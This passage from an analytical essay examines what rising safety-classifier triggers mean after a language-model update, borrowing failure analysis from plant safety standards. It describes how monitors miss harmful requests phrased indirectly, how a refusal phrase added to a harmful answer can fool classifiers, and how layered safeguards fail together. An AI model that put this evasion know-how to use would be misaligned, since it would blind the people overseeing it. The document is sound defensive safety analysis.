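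Attackers can also have accounts in both groups. If they discover that the new model is easier to jailbreak, they may work only from the accounts that have it, and triggers in that group would rise partly because it receives more attempts. The developer can detect this by counting attempts and refusals in each group. A random split divides people who join because of launch publicity equally between the groups, so the rollout can't show how much they added to the total number of triggers.

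The developer should run the fixed prompts and the replay before a rollout, because a rollout exposes the public to the new model's weaknesses if it is weaker. The developer can then check the rollout's results against the replay. In the example, the replay predicts that giving accounts the new model with the old classifier will add about 45 triggers per million. If the rollout adds 70, about 25 come from something the replay missed. The developer can look for these extra triggers in later turns of conversations, where people have been able to respond to the new model.

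## What does a rise in triggers say about the harm that gets through?

More harm gets through when triggers rise because the model gives more harmful answers, but usually not when they rise because of more false triggers. On the ordinary day in the invented example, the classifier misses 50 of the model's 500 harmful answers, so those 50 reach users. Doubling the pass-through rate, doubling the number of attempts, or raising the false-positive rate by a tenth would each raise triggers by 9%. The classifier would miss 100 harmful answers in either of the first two cases, but still 50 in the third.

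A true rise in demands therefore matters whoever caused it, as it does in a plant. The cause determines the remedy.

More triggers can also mean that less harm gets through. If a better classifier caught all 500 harmful answers, triggers would rise by 50, or 1%, and misses would fall to zero.

False triggers can do indirect damage when people have to act on them. Suppose the classifier only flags exchanges, and reviewers can check 5,000 a day. With 5,400 triggers, 400 would have to wait, and about 33 of those would involve real harm.

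### Why misses can grow faster than triggers

If the classifier catches 90% of the 500 additional harmful answers, as it did with the earlier ones, misses rise only from 50 to 100. The table shows what happens if it catches fewer.

| Share of the additional 500 caught | Total triggers | Rise in triggers | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5,400 | 9% | 100 |
| 60% | 5,250 | 6% | 250 |
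| 30% | 5,100 | 3% | 400 |
| 0% | 4,950 | 0% | 550 |

At 60%, misses rise fivefold while triggers rise 6%. For the same increase in harmful answers, the trigger count rises less when more of the harm gets through.

The developer also can't work out the number of misses from the size of the rise. If all 450 extra triggers are true and the classifier catches 90% of the new harm, there are 500 extra harmful answers a day, and the classifier misses 100 a day in total. If it catches only 60% of the new harm, there are 750 extra harmful answers a day, and it misses 350 in total.

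The classifier may do worse on the additional answers because requests that get past a model are often hard for a classifier to catch too. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) compared three versions of each of 647 harmful requests, all with the same intent. The blunt version stated the aim, while the indirect version only implied it. In eight tries at each request, the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B-IT complied at least once with 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones.

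Karne then ran four text classifiers and three monitors that used the model's activations on the requests, each set to fire on 1% of harmless prompts. They were weakest on the indirect requests, which the model answered most often. Of the indirect requests, the classifier Qwen3Guard caught 55% of those the model refused but only 26% of those it answered. Its overall catch rate on indirect requests, 40%, therefore overstates how much it adds to the model's own refusals.

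The model refused 344 of the requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. The best text classifier let 153 of the softer versions through (44%), and the worst let 321 through (93%). If an update led a model to answer 500 more requests of this kind, even the best classifier would miss about 220 of them. Its trigger count would not change, because it reads only the request. A classifier that reads answers might do better, since an answer can be explicit even when the request is not.

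Karne traces the overlap to bluntness, which both the model and the classifiers treat as a sign of harm. In one experiment, Karne left the text of the indirect requests unchanged but shifted Qwen3Guard's activations by the average difference between indirect and blunt requests. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of the answered requests, up from 26%. A shift calculated from harmless requests alone raised the flagged share to 96%, so the classifier was reacting largely to tone.

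Classifiers that read answers can pick up a similar weakness from their training data. According to *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026), developers often build this data with models that already refuse harmful requests. In two such data sets, answers to harmful prompts that contained a refusal phrase were almost always labelled harmless. Adding a refusal phrase to a harmful answer could then make a classifier judge it harmless. An updated model that apologises and then answers anyway could therefore do more harm without triggering the classifier more often.

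The classifier and the model it guards can also share an underlying model. Anthropic has tested classifiers made by retraining only the final layers of an existing model and sharing the rest with the guarded model. This saves a lot of computing: Anthropic's best method added about one layer's worth and detected slightly more than a separate classifier that added about 25%. Anthropic cautions that developers should test such a classifier against attackers who adapt to it before trusting this result.

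If the classifier is built on the same model it monitors, one update can weaken both the model's alignment and the classifier. If the pass-through rate doubled and the classifier's sensitivity halved to 45%, true triggers would stay at 450 and total triggers at 4,950, but misses would rise from 50 to 550. An update can also make a model harder to monitor even if the monitor doesn't change. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

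### Common-cause failure

Plant engineers use the term common-cause failure when one cause disables several layers of protection. IEC 61511, as adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, requires the hazard assessment to account for such failures across the control and safety systems. A note gives the example of a controller and a safety system built from similar equipment. The fault that makes the controller fail, and so makes the safety system necessary, may already have disabled the safety system.

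Engineers must then show that shared failures are unlikely enough for the level of safety the plant needs. They must consider whether the layers are independent, different in kind and physically separate. For instance, one question in the standard is whether the same material could plug both a relief valve and the safety system's sensors.

The standard calls for particular care when one device serves both layers, because a shared sensor that fails can create a demand and leave the safety system unable to respond. Engineers may share a device only after an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. Self-assessment, in which a model judges its own conversations, resembles the shared sensor. Under the plant standard, a developer could use it but would first have to estimate how often the model both answers a harmful request and judges the conversation harmless.

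Recent measurements suggest that AI safeguards often fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks on the actions of AI agents, using 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their failures were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases. Both missed it in 5.2%, so when one judge missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time.

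A set of 174 fixed text patterns complemented an AI judge much better than a second judge did. Together, the patterns and the judge missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. But the patterns alone missed more than half of the dangerous actions in an unfamiliar collection, and Yang's tests included no attacker who adapted to the checks. A model's refusals combined with a classifier built from a language model probably resemble the pair of judges more closely than the judge and patterns, though Yang did not test that combination.

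Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for the share of inputs that get past two layers:

share past both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that get past each layer when tested separately, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. Suppose a model and an input classifier each let through 10% of 5,000 attempts. If their failures are independent, 50 attempts get past both. A correlation of 0.1 raises this to 95. Yang found a median correlation of 0.43 for pairs of AI judges, counting referrals to a human as misses. At that correlation, about 240 attempts would get past both layers.

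Separating the two layers would probably not remove all of this overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards around an older open-weight model. Among pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard classifier, 71% of the association disappeared when they controlled for how easily the unprotected model produced each kind of harmful content. Much of the overlap therefore came from the requests themselves, which new training data for one layer would not change.

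A second layer is still useful because it can block what the first lets through. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues more generally for several layers of protection, on the ground that no single technique guarantees sufficient safety.

The benefit of an extra layer varies. In Karne's tests, combining two monitors barely helped when the pair was held to the same 1% false-positive rate as a single monitor. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that adding a probe to a separate classifier made the system more robust. That paper studied jailbreaks and classifiers trained for specific dangers, while Karne studied plain rewording and general-purpose monitors. A developer can't assume that either result will hold for its own product.

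### What each cause calls for

Once the diagnostic tests have identified the cause, the developer can choose a remedy.

| Cause of the 9% rise | Harmful answers missed per day | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The pass-through rate has doubled | 100 | Retrain the model or return to the old one |
| Attempts have doubled | 100 | Restrict or suspend the accounts responsible |
| The classifier misfires more often | 50 | Recalibrate or retrain the classifier |
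| More harmless specialists use the product | 50 | Retrain the classifier on their kind of work, or give vetted users different rules |

Returning to the old model is quick, but users lose whatever the update improved. It also does little if the new model didn't cause the extra attempts. With 10,000 attempts and the old pass-through rate of 10%, the classifier would still miss 100 harmful answers a day. To get back to 50 through model training alone, the developer would have to halve the pass-through rate to 5%.

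Acting on accounts works best when a few of them cause the rise. If one customer made all 5,000 extra attempts, suspending that customer would bring misses back to 50. Anthropic can also take a milder step and automatically add instructions to a model's system prompt when a classifier detects that a user may be trying to generate spam or malware. If thousands of accounts each make one or two attempts, suspensions will not help much, and the developer has to strengthen the model or the classifier.

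More harm gets through while the developer looks for the cause. When engineers find a dangerous fault in a safety function that has no backup, IEC 61511 lets the plant keep running during the repair only if other measures reduce the risk at least as much as the function did when it worked. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is to lower the classifier's threshold during the investigation.

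With 1,000 harmful answers a day, the classifier would need a sensitivity of 95% to keep misses at 50. If scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, lowering the threshold enough to do this would raise false triggers from 4,500 to about 15,500 a day. This may be acceptable for a week, but a developer that left the threshold there would be disrupting harmless users to make up for a weaker model.

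Raising a classifier's threshold to reduce false triggers also lets more harm through, and retraining the classifier can do the same. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful requests and ordinary harmless prompts, which raised the share of answered indirect requests it caught from 24% to 42%. Karne then added 1,350 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, a natural way to reduce false triggers. The share caught fell to about 4%, apparently because the classifier had learned to treat indirect wording as safe.

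Training on direct and indirect versions of both harmful and harmless requests worked much better, raising the share to 89%. But it also increased false triggers on harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process, from 0.4% to 9.4%.

A retrained classifier should be tested on the harmful answers that the model actually gives, because a better score on a general test may not reduce the harm that gets through. In Yang's study, an extra set of rules cut the rule layer's own misses by a fifth, but a group of three AI judges would already have stopped everything the extra rules newly caught.

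### A forecast before release

The plant standard's comparison of assumed and actual demand rates also suggests what a developer could do before an update. Under the same standard, if a planned change to the safety system would affect safety, engineers must return to the earliest stage of the design work that it affects. For a model update, a similar procedure could look like this:

1. Before release, the developer replays stored traffic through the new model and classifier and predicts the number of triggers per million exchanges and how many will be true. It also measures the pass-through rate on a fixed set of prompts and the classifier's sensitivity to the new model's harmful answers.
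2. It records these figures with a range for each, the classifier version and threshold, and the mix of traffic it assumed.
3. After release, it counts triggers, reviews a sample and compares the results with the forecast.
4. If a result falls outside its range, the developer reopens its safety argument, the written case for why the product is safe enough to offer.

The forecast should cover true triggers separately. If harmful answers doubled, true triggers would double too, but total triggers would rise by only 9%, which would fall within most reasonable forecast ranges.

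Harmful answers that the classifier misses are much harder to predict directly. In the example, they occur once in 200,000 exchanges on an ordinary day, which is at the limit of what OpenAI's replay method can measure. After release, a developer can look for misses with a slower, more thorough classifier. Anthropic, for example, uses more powerful classifiers offline to identify jailbreaks. But if both classifiers have the same weakness, they will both miss the harmful answers that exploit it.

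### Are such forecasts too uncertain to bind anyone?

One objection is that nobody can predict triggers well enough to hold a developer to the forecast. Williams and colleagues found a median error of a factor of 1.5, which gives a forecast of 450 true triggers a range of 300 to 675. A doubling to 900 would fall outside that range, but if forecasts err equally often in both directions, about a quarter of them would be too low by more than a factor of 1.5 even when nothing was wrong.

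This objection would be strong if exceeding the range forced the developer to withdraw the model, but it is much weaker if it only leads to an investigation, since reviewing a few hundred triggers takes little work compared with training a model. Plant engineers also work with rough figures, such as the refinery's assumed demand rate, which was too low by a factor of about 30. OpenAI's forecasts have been good enough to inform its mitigations and deployment decisions, according to *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026).

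Even a crude forecast can reveal a large mistake. The Next Web reported on the 133 million contractor chats that Anthropic ran with its bioweapon filters off. If Anthropic had predicted just one trigger per million chats, it would have expected 133, and a count of zero would have been a reason to check whether the filters were on.

A developer could also avoid ever being wrong by choosing a very wide range, so the safety argument should have to hold at the top of the range. If the developer allows for up to 900 true triggers a day at 90% sensitivity, it has to show that the product is acceptable with 100 missed harmful answers a day. Similarly, a plant designer who is unsure about the demand rate has to build a more reliable safety function to cover a higher rate.

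User behavior is the hardest part to forecast, because a developer can't know whether a new jailbreak will spread in the week of the launch. But the developer can state the forecast for a given number of attempts, so that a surge in attempts departs from the recorded assumptions. Such a surge is still a reason to reopen the safety argument, because the classifier will miss more harmful answers even if the model hasn't changed.

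Enforcement is also difficult. OpenAI notes that privacy generally prevents outside evaluators from seeing real user conversations. An auditor without that access could confirm that the developer wrote its forecast before the release, but would have to rely on the developer's count afterwards.

Some changes will still be too small to detect with any such forecast. If the pass-through rate rose from 10% to 11%, true triggers would go from 450 to 495 a day and misses from 50 to 55. Both would be well within the forecast range, but over a year the classifier would miss about 1,800 more harmful answers.
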